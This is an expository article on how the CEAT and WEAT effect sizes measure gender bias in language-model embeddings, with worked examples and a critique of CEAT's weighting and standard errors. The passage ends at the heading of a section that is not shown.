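# The CEAT effect size for bias in embeddings, and why it can miss differences between trained classifiers

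## Where bias can be measured in a text classifier

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, designed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) to score social bias in a language model. The test gives a single number for how strongly the model associates, for example, men's names with careers and women's names with family. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained text classifiers that differed widely in how they treated women and men, but the classifiers' CEAT scores were almost the same, between 0.22 and 0.29.

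If a bias score stays the same when the classifiers change, it may be a poor measure of bias, or it may be a fair measure of a part of the classifier that changed little. To tell which, we need to know the parts of a text classifier and which part each kind of measurement uses.

### Encoder and classification head

Language models represent each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the word's embedding. Older systems used static embeddings, which gave a word the same vector wherever it occurred, so "bank" had one vector for both the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Newer models compute a contextual embedding, a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the whole text around it. In the smaller version of BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018, a contextual embedding has 768 numbers. Guo and Caliskan take these embeddings from the model's top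 layer.

The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, even though the second is twice as long. The similarity of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 0.

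Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used this measure to test how much context changes a word's vector. If a model ignored context, "dog" would have the same vector in a sentence about a dog on a road and in one about a dog trying to get bacon, and the similarity would be 1. In BERT and two other models, the vectors for one word were further apart in the higher layers. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's embeddings. Ethayarajh also found that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, two words picked at random have a cosine similarity close to 1. A raw similarity of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that model and layer.

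A text classifier adds a classification head on top of a language model. Orgad and colleagues write the whole as f∘g. The encoder g is the language model, which turns a text into vectors, and the head f turns those vectors into a probability for each possible label. Their main encoder is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For predicting occupations, their head is a single linear layer.

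The encoder and head are connected as in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A special marker goes in front of every text, and the encoder's final vector for that marker represents the whole text. The head multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights with one row per label, then rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. With 28 occupations and 768 numbers in the vector, the matrix has 21,504 weights, a tiny fraction of the number of parameters in the encoder.

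Developers commonly train such a classifier in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, the developer starts from an encoder g that has already learned from a large body of text, adds a new head f, and adjusts the parameters of both on labelled examples of the task. The alternative is to freeze the encoder. The developer runs every text through g once, stores the vectors, and trains only f on them, which leaves g unchanged.

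### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Bias can be measured at either of two points, in the vectors that leave the encoder or in the predictions that leave the head. Let X stand for the texts, Y for their correct labels, R for the classifier's predictions and Z for the gender attached to each text. Orgad and colleagues define an intrinsic measure as a function

I(g(X), Z)

and an extrinsic measure as a function

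E(X, Y, R, Z).

Each returns a single number. For an extrinsic measure, a value further from zero means more bias.

The first formula does not include the head f, so two classifiers that share a frozen encoder get the same score on any intrinsic measure, however differently they treat women and men. Fine-tuned classifiers have different encoders, so their intrinsic scores can differ, but those differences need not match the differences in their predictions.

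CEAT is an intrinsic measure. It uses sentences from Reddit and represents gender with lists of men's and women's names, so the calculation does not use the classifier's task. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from frozen vectors, is also intrinsic.

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) divides extrinsic measures into those of performance, which compare predictions with the correct labels, and those that use predictions alone. An example of the second kind is the difference between the probabilities a language model assigns to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer".

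They argue that researchers should rely mainly on extrinsic measures because these connect to a definite harm. If an employer filters job applications with a classifier that picks out qualified men more often than qualified women, qualified women lose out. It is much less clear what happens to anyone when men's names merely lie closer to career words than women's names do. Even so, a third of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed reported only intrinsic measures. More recently, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that intrinsic measures can disagree with one another, and that an intrinsic score can change while the model's behavior on a task stays the same.

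The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is different from the one psychologists draw between implicit and explicit bias. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, use intrinsic and extrinsic to describe where a bias resides, and implicit and explicit to describe how openly it shows. A classifier that overlooks women surgeons has an extrinsic bias that is also implicit, because no single prediction mentions gender.

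### Two tasks: occupations and pronouns

Extrinsic measures need a task, and Orgad and colleagues used two. The first is to predict a person's occupation from their biography. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that open with a name followed by an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The first sentence of each biography supplies the correct label, which the classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. In an invented example, the first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the classifier should predict "nurse" from only the remaining text, which describes her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support.

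Orgad and Belinkov report that women make up 91% of the nurses in the dataset, 45% of the professors and 15% of the surgeons. A classifier that detects gender can use it as a shortcut to predict occupation.

The second task is coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces a test for it called WinoBias. Each of its 3,160 sentences has two people identified by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Orgad and colleagues give the example "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy." The pronoun refers to the physician, whether it is "he" or "she". In the US labor statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, 38% of physicians are women, so the version with "he" is pro-stereotypical and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical.

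Some WinoBias sentences, like this one, require knowledge of the world to resolve, while others can be resolved from their grammar. A system passes if it does equally well on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. Performance is compared using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct. On the sentences that require world knowledge, the best published system of the time scored 76.0 in the pro-stereotypical condition and 49.4 in the anti-stereotypical one. Zhao and colleagues caution that failing WinoBias shows that a system has gender bias, but passing does not show that it has none.

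Orgad and colleagues trained their coreference systems on OntoNotes, a general collection of annotated text, and used WinoBias only for testing. They treated each WinoBias sentence as a classification problem, in which linking the pronoun to the right occupation is a true positive and linking it to the other occupation is a false positive. This lets them apply the measures below to both tasks.

### Measuring the gap

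The true positive rate (TPR) for an occupation is the share of people in it whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The TPR gap for an occupation y is the rate for women minus the rate for men:

gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

One of the classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. The difference between these true positive rates (TPRs) is 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test biographies but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it to find surgeons would start from a pool even more male than the profession. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) still uses the TPR difference on these biographies as one of its three extrinsic measures.

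Orgad and colleagues reduce the 28 gaps, one per occupation, to a single number in two ways. One is the sum of the absolute gaps, which ignores their direction. The other is the Pearson correlation between the gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A value near 1 means the classifier favors women in occupations where women are common and men where men are common. Three made-up classifiers with only three occupations show how the two summaries can disagree.

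| | Gap for nurses (91% women) | Gap for professors (45% women) | Gap for surgeons (15% women) | Sum of absolute gaps | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Classifier B | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Classifier C | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Classifiers A and B have the same correlation, though the gaps in A are ten times as large. A and C have the same sum, but the gaps follow the existing imbalance in who does which job only in A. A large fall in the correlation is therefore good evidence that a classifier's errors no longer follow that imbalance, but weaker evidence that the errors have become small.

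In the original Bias in Bios experiments, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on how the classifier represented the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his", the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The correlation also depends on where the shares of women come from. For occupation prediction, Orgad and colleagues calculate them from the training data, and for WinoBias they take them from labor statistics. The two sources can differ widely. Women are 37% of the accountants in Bias in Bios but 61% in the statistics behind WinoBias, so the same gap for accountants would count as stereotypical under one set of figures and anti-stereotypical under the other.

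Several further measures appear alongside the TPR gap:

- The false positive rate (FPR) gap is the difference between women and men outside an occupation in the share whom the classifier wrongly assigns to it.
- The precision gap is the difference between women and men whom the classifier assigns to an occupation in the share who really belong to it.
- Independence holds if the classifier's predictions have the same distribution for women as for men, whatever their actual occupations.
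- Separation holds if the predictions have the same distribution for women and men who share an actual occupation.
- Sufficiency holds if actual occupations have the same distribution for women and men who receive the same prediction.

For the last three, Orgad and colleagues measure the distance between each gender's distribution and the distribution for everyone, then add the distances. A total of zero means the condition holds exactly. They use a different distance formula for sufficiency, so a sufficiency score of 9 can't be compared directly with a separation score of 0.3.

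Some of these measures depend strongly on the composition of the test data. Orgad and Belinkov evaluated the same kind of classifier, trained on the same data, on the original biographies and on a subset with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The TPR gap hardly changed, with its correlation going from 0.78 to 0.75 and its sum from 2.35 to 2.38. The sufficiency score rose from 1.94 to 9.15, and the correlation for the precision gap changed sign, from 0.71 to −0.89. They attribute this to the classifier labeling too many women as nurses. Those predictions are usually right when most nurses in the test set are women, but many more of them are wrong when the test set is balanced.

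The TPR gap avoids this problem because each rate is calculated for one gender within one occupation, and changing the size of that group does not systematically change the share the classifier gets right. This is a good reason to give the TPR gap more weight than the other measures. Orgad and colleagues balanced the test set in their occupation experiments anyway.

All of these measures compare only two groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography and acknowledge that a binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". WinoBias contrasts male with female pronouns, and CEAT's gender test contrasts men's names with women's. Orgad and colleagues call the binary variable a major limitation of their study and describe it as trans-exclusive. Their results don't show how any of these classifiers would treat a biography written with "they".

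## The effect size of an embedding association test

CEAT runs an older test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), many times. Each run uses one sentence for every word and yields an effect size, d. The CEAT score is a weighted average of these effect sizes, so the meaning of a score of 0.22 or 0.29 depends on what d measures.

### From reaction times to word vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT by adapting a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), to word embeddings. The IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, asks people to pair categories of words as quickly as they can. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than at doing the reverse. Psychologists take the difference in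 speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the categories.

WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, so a small angle between two vectors plays the role of a fast response. It needs two target sets, X and Y, which stand for the concepts under study, and two attribute sets, A and B, which stand for the qualities that people may associate with them. Caliskan and colleagues copied their lists from psychological studies. Their test 6 uses these:

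- X, men's names: John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill
- Y, women's names: Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna
- A, career words: executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career
- B, family words: home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives

The test uses several words for each concept because a single word can mislead. "Bill" can be a man's name, an invoice or a draft law, but averaging over eight names reduces the effect of this ambiguity.

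The first step is to give every name w an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

For "John", this is his average similarity to the eight career words minus his average similarity to the eight family words. A positive score means that the vector for "John" is closer to the career words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

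d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all names in X and Y

A separate permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It regroups the sixteen names into two sets of eight in every possible way, of which there are 12,870. The p-value is the share of regroupings in which the first set's total association score exceeds the second's by more than it does in the real grouping. (Caliskan and colleagues describe this in words as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets, and Guo and Caliskan follow the formula.)

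Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a collection of static embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. Test 6 gave a d of 1.81 with a p-value below 0.001, so men's names were closer to career words, relative to family words, than women's names were. The same test gave 1.89 on a second collection, word2vec. Results differed more on a test of whether young people's names are closer to pleasant words than old people's names, which gave 1.21 in GloVe and −0.08 in word2vec.

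### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two names in each set. Suppose the men's names have association scores of 0.06 and 0.02, and the women's names have scores of 0.00 and 0.04. The means are 0.04 and 0.02, a difference of 0.02. The four scores have an overall mean of 0.03, and their standard deviation is

√[(0.03² + 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.01²) / 4] = 0.0224

so d = 0.02 / 0.0224, or about 0.89. The table compares this with three variations.

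| | Scores in X | Scores in Y | Difference in means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0224 | 0.89 |
| Every score times ten | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.89 |
| Wider spread within each set | 0.10, −0.02 | −0.04, 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0608 | 0.33 |
| No spread within each set | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 2.00 |

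Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gap between men's and women's names and the standard deviation by ten, so d stays the same. Adding a constant to every score also leaves d unchanged, because the constant drops out of both the difference and the standard deviation. In the last two rows, the gap is the same as in the original, 0.02, but d ranges from 0.33 to 2.

For the first row, the permutation test gives a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17. Four names allow only six groupings, and one of them (0.06 and 0.04 against 0.02 and 0.00) has a larger difference than the real one. With so few words, a d of 0.89 is weak evidence of an association.

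The example uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of scores, four. Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of scores, which would lower d from 0.89 to 0.77. With sixteen names, the choice changes d by only about 3%.

### Why d cannot exceed 2

When X and Y have the same number of words, the variance of all the scores (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts. Let D be the difference between the two means and W the average of the variances within the two sets. Each set's mean lies D/2 from the overall mean, so the total variance is W + D²/4, and

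d = D / √(W + D²/4)

If W is zero, the denominator is half the absolute value of D and d is 2, or −2 if D is negative. Any spread within the sets makes the denominator larger and brings d closer to zero. In the original example, W is 0.0004 and D²/4 is 0.0001, which add up to the variance of 0.0005 found above.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove the same limits with a different proof. They add that d reaches 2 only if the scores in Y are the exact negatives of those in X. This condition is too strict, since scores of 0.04 and 0.02 also give 2 in the last row of the table. It is enough for all the words within each set to have the same score and for the two sets' scores to differ.

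The effect size d measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the variation among their words. It does not measure the distance itself, and it does not quite measure whether a cutoff could separate the sets. For example, a cutoff between 0.01 and 0.02 perfectly separates scores of 0.10 and 0.02 from scores of 0.01 and −0.07, but d is only about 1.5 because the scores within each set differ so much. Schröder and colleagues point out that changing this variation changes d even if the sets remain just as separable.

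There is a reason to divide by the standard deviation all the same. Let â be the average of the career vectors after rescaling each to length one, and b̂ the same for the family vectors. Schröder and colleagues show that

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) · ‖â − b̂‖

No name can have an association score above ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the two averages. A model that places career and family words close together can therefore produce only small scores, wherever it places the names. Dividing by the standard deviation gives d the same possible range in every model, but equal values of d don't imply equal gaps. A d of 0.89 could come from a gap of 0.02 in one model and 0.20 in another. In an earlier draft, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) warned that WEAT can underestimate bias and that its results are not comparable between embeddings.

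As an intrinsic measure, d is even further removed from errors or harms. A high association may accurately describe the world. Using a related statistic for single words, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly GloVe's vectors for 50 occupations were associated with women and the share of women in those jobs.

### Small, medium and large

Researchers usually describe d using the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Guo and Caliskan use 0.5 and 0.8 as the thresholds for medium and large bias in CEAT. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which extends WEAT to whole sentences, says that, among significant results, "a larger effect size reflects a more severe bias". The worked example does not support that reading, because d stayed the same when the gap grew tenfold.

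The labels are conventions, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mark any particular change in a model. The scores of 0.22 to 0.29 that Orgad and colleagues found for their classifiers are small by Cohen's standard, but they are not zero. Even a score of zero would not show that the names are free of gendered or other associations. Suppose half of the men's names score 0.3 and half score −0.3, and the same is true of the women's names. Every name then has a strong association with either career or family, but the two means are equal, so d is 0. Schröder and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and conclude that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

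If all sixteen names had the same association score, d would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. If the scores were almost identical, d would depend entirely on the tiny differences between them, and it could be anything from −2 to 2 even though the model treats men's and women's names practically alike.

Cohen's labels also come from a slightly different scale. His d usually divides by the standard deviation within the groups, √W in the notation above, and has no maximum. WEAT's denominator also includes the gap between the groups, which compresses high values. A conventional d of 0.8 corresponds to 0.74 in WEAT, so the labels are still roughly right at the lower end. They are not much use at the upper end, where GloVe's 1.81 on test 6 corresponds to a conventional d of about 4.2.

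That 1.81 is not directly comparable with the human result, because the IAT's effect size depends on variation in human response times, while WEAT's depends on variation among sixteen names. As Caliskan and colleagues put it, the "subjects" in WEAT are words and not people. The first version of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, reports an effect size of 0.72 for the 38,797 people who completed the online career and family IAT. GloVe's effect size is two and a half times as large, but that does not mean GloVe is two and a half times as biased as people.

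### Negative scores

A negative d means the association runs opposite to the one the researchers set up. On test 6, it would mean that women's names are closer to career words, relative to family words, than men's names are. Swapping either X and Y or A and B turns a d of 0.9 into −0.9 without changing the strength of the association, so −0.9 is not a lower level of bias than 0. Guo and Caliskan describe their negative results as associations that go against the stereotype.

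The usual permutation test is one-sided, so it tests only for an association in the predicted direction. This can make a table of results misleading. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a 2026 account of the European BIAS project's work, applies WEAT to Icelandic word embeddings and marks whether each test detected bias. One test, of sexual orientation, gender identity and success, has a d of −1.36 and a p-value of 0.83, and is marked as no bias detected. The p-value shows only that there is no evidence for the predicted association. The evidence for the reverse association is also weak here, since up to 17% of regroupings would give a result at least as far in that direction. But a p-value near 1 would get the same mark, despite being strong evidence of a reversed association.

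The same table shows that tests can rank differently by effect size than by significance. One test of gender and fields of study has a d of 1.01, but its p-value of 0.062 is above the project's significance threshold of 0.05. One version of the test of gender, mathematics and the arts has a smaller d, 0.90, but is significant, with a p-value of 0.043.

### Different associations behind the same score

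On test 6, the numerator of d combines four average similarities: men's names with career words, men's names with family words, and the same two for women's names. Many combinations of the four give the same result. The models in the following table are invented. The association scores within each set of names have a standard deviation of 0.10 in the first four models and 0.001 in the last.

| | Men and career | Men and family | Women and career | Women and family | Difference in means | d |
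|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite associations | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Only men's names lean either way | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Only women's names lean either way | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| All names lean towards career | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| All vectors nearly parallel | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 1.41 |

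A high score on test 6 does not show which of several biases a model has, though correcting each would require different changes. The common summary, that the model associates men with careers and women with families, describes only the first model and, far more faintly, the last. In the second, women's names are no closer to family words than to career words. In the fourth, women's names are closer to career words, but less so than men's. The 2021 draft by Schröder and colleagues calls a tendency of all the words to lean the same way "skew" and a difference between groups "stereotype", and d measures only stereotype.

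Cosine similarity is of little use for the last model. The model's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, as Ethayarajh found in the last layer of GPT-2, so every similarity is close to 1. The gap between men's and women's names is a hundredth of what it is in the other models, but d doesn't show this because it ignores scale. A difference in the third decimal place may still be real, but it is so small relative to what all the words have in common that one would want other evidence before calling it a social bias.

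Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that distances between embeddings "lack any intuitive interpretation" but say their results do not depend on interpreting them. This is a good defense of their original claim that the associations in web text run in the same direction as human ones. It helps much less in judging whether one model is more biased than another, because that is a question about size. Reporting the four averages and the standard deviation next to d would remove most of the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

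### Averaging before testing

Test 6 starts from 256 cosine similarities, one for each pairing of a name with an attribute word. WEAT averages these into sixteen association scores, then calculates the standard deviation of those scores. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* that this creates false confidence. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so a difference that is modest relative to the spread of the individual similarities can look large relative to the spread of the averages.

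To illustrate this, they drew 256 similarities at random from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so no real bias was present. From all the ways of splitting the sixteen simulated words into two sets, they deliberately picked an unusual one, with a d of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086. They then used the individual similarities to compare the two target sets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for attribute set A, and from −0.03 to 0.009 for B, which includes zero. A reader who saw only the "large" effect size would probably expect larger differences than these.

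If individual similarities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, an association score based on eight words from each attribute set has a standard deviation of 0.04. A gap between the target sets is then twice as large relative to the standard deviation of the association scores as it is relative to that of the raw similarities. Longer attribute lists increase the distortion. On the same assumptions, a true gap of 0.04 gives a d of about 0.89 with eight words in each attribute set and about 1.32 with twenty-five. The effect size therefore depends partly on how many attribute words the researchers chose.

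Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also make the stronger claim that about 38% of simulations without any bias produced a d at least as extreme as 1.27. This cannot be right for the formula above. Their plot's scale extends to 5, although d cannot exceed 2, and the 38% is inconsistent with their own p-value for the same score. With sixteen independent association scores, a d of 1.27 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.1 with 14 degrees of freedom, and chance produces a value at least that extreme a little less than 1% of the time. In their simulation, averaging made the effect size look larger than the raw similarities would suggest, but it did not make the permutation test unreliable.

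Caliskan and colleagues average over words because they regard the variation between individual words as noise from words with several meanings. But if "salary" and "management" really do have different relations to men's names, averaging hides a difference that a reader would want to know about.

With real embeddings, unlike independent random numbers, all sixteen names share the same attribute words, and the permutation test reshuffles the names while keeping those words fixed. A low p-value is therefore evidence about these particular career and family words, and another list might give a different result. In the Icelandic tests, two versions of the test of gender, mathematics and the arts gave effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.90.

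Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose to keep all the individual similarities and fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to them. The model estimates an average distance for each target word and for the whole list, with an uncertainty range for each estimate. They add two control groups, neutral words and words about people that carry no particular stereotype, to show what an ordinary distance looks like. When they applied this method to word lists for gender, race and religion in three sets of static embeddings, the uncertainty ranges were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped words and the controls were not very large.

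## How CEAT combines thousands of effect sizes into one

WEAT needs one vector for each word, but BERT computes a new one for every sentence that contains the word, so WEAT can give many different answers for the same model. Test 6 uses 32 words, so even with only two sentences for each word, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways to choose one vector per word, and each choice has its own effect size, d. CEAT draws 10,000 of these choices at random. Its score, the combined effect size (CES), is the weighted average of their effect sizes.

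### Templates and Reddit comments

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* first applied WEAT to models like BERT, using hand-written templates such as "This is Katie" that add very little meaning to the word being tested. Guo and Caliskan objected that a bias can appear in one context and not in another. When they gave BERT a sentence about what men or women "excel in" and left the last word blank, it filled in "science" for men and "sports" for women. When the sentence was about what a man or woman "is known for", it filled in "wit" for both. A few templates therefore sample only a few effect sizes from the whole distribution, and these may not be typical.

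They instead used 500 million Reddit comments from 2014 to approximate the contexts in which each word naturally occurs. They kept only four words on either side of the word of interest, according to Husse and Spitz (2022) in *Mind Your Bias*.

A word's vector also reflects what the comment's writer was talking about. If people on Reddit mostly mention Amy when they discuss weddings, BERT's vector for "Amy" will move towards family words, even if the name alone would not have put it there. Guo and Caliskan suggest that their negative scores arise because some words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. A CEAT score therefore depends on both the model and the comments. Models can still be compared on the same comments, but the score of any one model is harder to interpret. Husse and Spitz add that Reddit's users are predominantly young, male and American.

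### The algorithm

CEAT has six steps:

1. Collect comments that contain each word in the test.
2. Run each comment through the model and store the vector for the word. Some models split rare words into pieces, in which case CEAT uses the vector of the last piece.
3. Pick one stored vector at random for every word, without reusing vectors unless the word has too few comments.
4. Calculate d from these vectors.
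5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N effect sizes, normally 10,000.
6. Pool the effect sizes.

The pooling method comes from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of separate studies. A fixed-effects model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, while a random-effects model assumes that the true effects differ and estimates their average. Guo and Caliskan chose a random-effects model because they expect the strength of a bias to change with context.

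Let dᵢ be the effect size from draw i, Vᵢ its in-sample variance and Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ. The first task is to estimate how much the effect sizes vary beyond what Vᵢ would produce:

Q = Σ Wᵢdᵢ² − (Σ Wᵢdᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ

c = Σ Wᵢ − Σ Wᵢ² / Σ Wᵢ

σ²_between = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or zero if this is negative

The between-sample variance σ²_between then goes into the weight of each draw, vᵢ, and the weights give the combined effect size, its standard error and its p-value:

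vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²_between)

CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|CES| / SE)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The p-value is two-sided, so the test can detect an association in either direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three draws have effect sizes of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and that the standard deviations of their association scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. Squaring the standard deviations gives Vᵢ values of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.0025. Then Q is 52, c is 533 and σ²_between is 0.094. The three draws get 34%, 32% and 34% of the total weight, and the CES is 0.498, almost the same as the plain average of 0.5. The standard error is 0.18 and p is 0.006.

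### What the weights do

The check in this part and the next uses Guo and Caliskan's formulas but is not in their paper. They set Vᵢ equal to the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d. This is an odd choice because the in-sample variance in a meta-analysis normally measures how uncertain a study's effect size is. For a standardized difference between two groups of eight, that variance is roughly 0.25 + d²/32, or 0.26 when d is 0.5. CEAT's Vᵢ instead measures how much the words' association scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.05, Vᵢ is 0.0025, about a hundred times smaller than 0.26.

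Vᵢ is also on the wrong scale. It depends on the size of the cosine similarities, while σ²_between depends only on the effect sizes, so adding them makes little sense. If every association score in the example were ten times as large, the three effect sizes would stay the same, but the CES would fall from 0.498 to 0.467 and p would rise from 0.006 to 0.16.

Real association scores do not vary enough for this to matter much. When Vᵢ is small, σ²_between makes up nearly all of Vᵢ + σ²_between, and the weights are almost equal. The algebra is simplest if every draw has the same V. Let S be the standard deviation of the N effect sizes. Then σ²_between is S² − V (as long as S² is larger than V), V cancels out of the weights, the CES is a plain average, and

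SE = S / √N

Therefore, neither the wrong variance nor the random-effects model changes the CES much. A simple average of the 10,000 effect sizes would give nearly the same score.

### Significance and magnitude

The standard error is a bigger problem. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for 10,000 draws is 0.4/100, or 0.004. A CES of 0.05, a quarter of what Cohen called a small effect, is 12.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻³⁶. Even a CES of 0.01 is significant at the usual 5% level.

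Guo and Caliskan ran 14 tests on four models with randomly drawn sentences, and all 56 results were significant, including a score of −0.01 for BERT on young and old people's names. When they repeated the tests with 1,000 draws, five of the 56 results were no longer significant, although no score changed by as much as 0.1. They suggest increasing N, the number of draws, by 500 at a time for results near the significance threshold. But the researcher chooses N, and unless the true average is exactly zero, a large enough N will make any result significant.

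The formula for the standard error treats the 10,000 draws as independent studies, which they are not. Studies in a meta-analysis usually have different participants, but every draw of test 6 uses the same sixteen names and sixteen attribute words, and only the sentences change. The small standard error means that we know the average for these words on these comments very precisely, but not whether other names, such as Peter and Emily, would give the same result as John and Amy.

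A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty CEAT leaves out. With eight independent names in each group, the standard error of d in a single draw is about 0.5, a variance of 0.25. Averaging over thousands of draws removes nearly all the variance that comes from the sentences, but not the variance that comes from the choice of names. If lasting differences between names account for a third of the variance in association scores, the remaining standard error is √(0.25/3), or 0.29, about seventy times CEAT's standard error of 0.004. A score of 0.9 would probably still show bias with different names, but a score of 0.2 might not.

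Statisticians know this problem from ordinary meta-analyses. *Quantitative evidence synthesis*, a guide for environmental scientists, says that ignoring the dependence between effect sizes is unlikely to bias the average but makes its standard error too small. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* notes that the resulting tests generally reject null hypotheses too often.

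Permutation tests avoid this problem because they treat the words as the units, but when the word lists are short, they can have too little power to detect real associations. In an experiment on the gender associations of occupations, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) reports that only the two most female-associated words were significant in a permutation test, while most words were significant in a test on word counts. A hierarchical model like the one Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted to static embeddings seems a better solution. With an average for each name and a separate term for variation between sentences, it could use all the data without counting every sentence as a new name.

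A statistically significant result can also be too small to matter. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) re-examines earlier findings of bias using a statistical model with random effects, and reports one result that is significant at the 95% level but has an effect size of only 0.06. The paper argues that researchers should report both significance and effect size, and this applies equally to CEAT.

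Some recent papers that use CEAT report a different kind of p-value. *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applies the test to teaching material written by AI, and *Instructional Agents* (2025) applies it to material from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. *Instructional Agents* reports a racial bias score of 0.076 with a p-value of 0.44. With a standard error of 0.004, CEAT's formula would give a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰. The two differ probably because *Instructional Agents* reports mean p-values, which appear to be averages over individual draws. The scores, all below 0.2 in absolute value, support the conclusion that the material shows no notable bias better than these p-values do.

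### The original results

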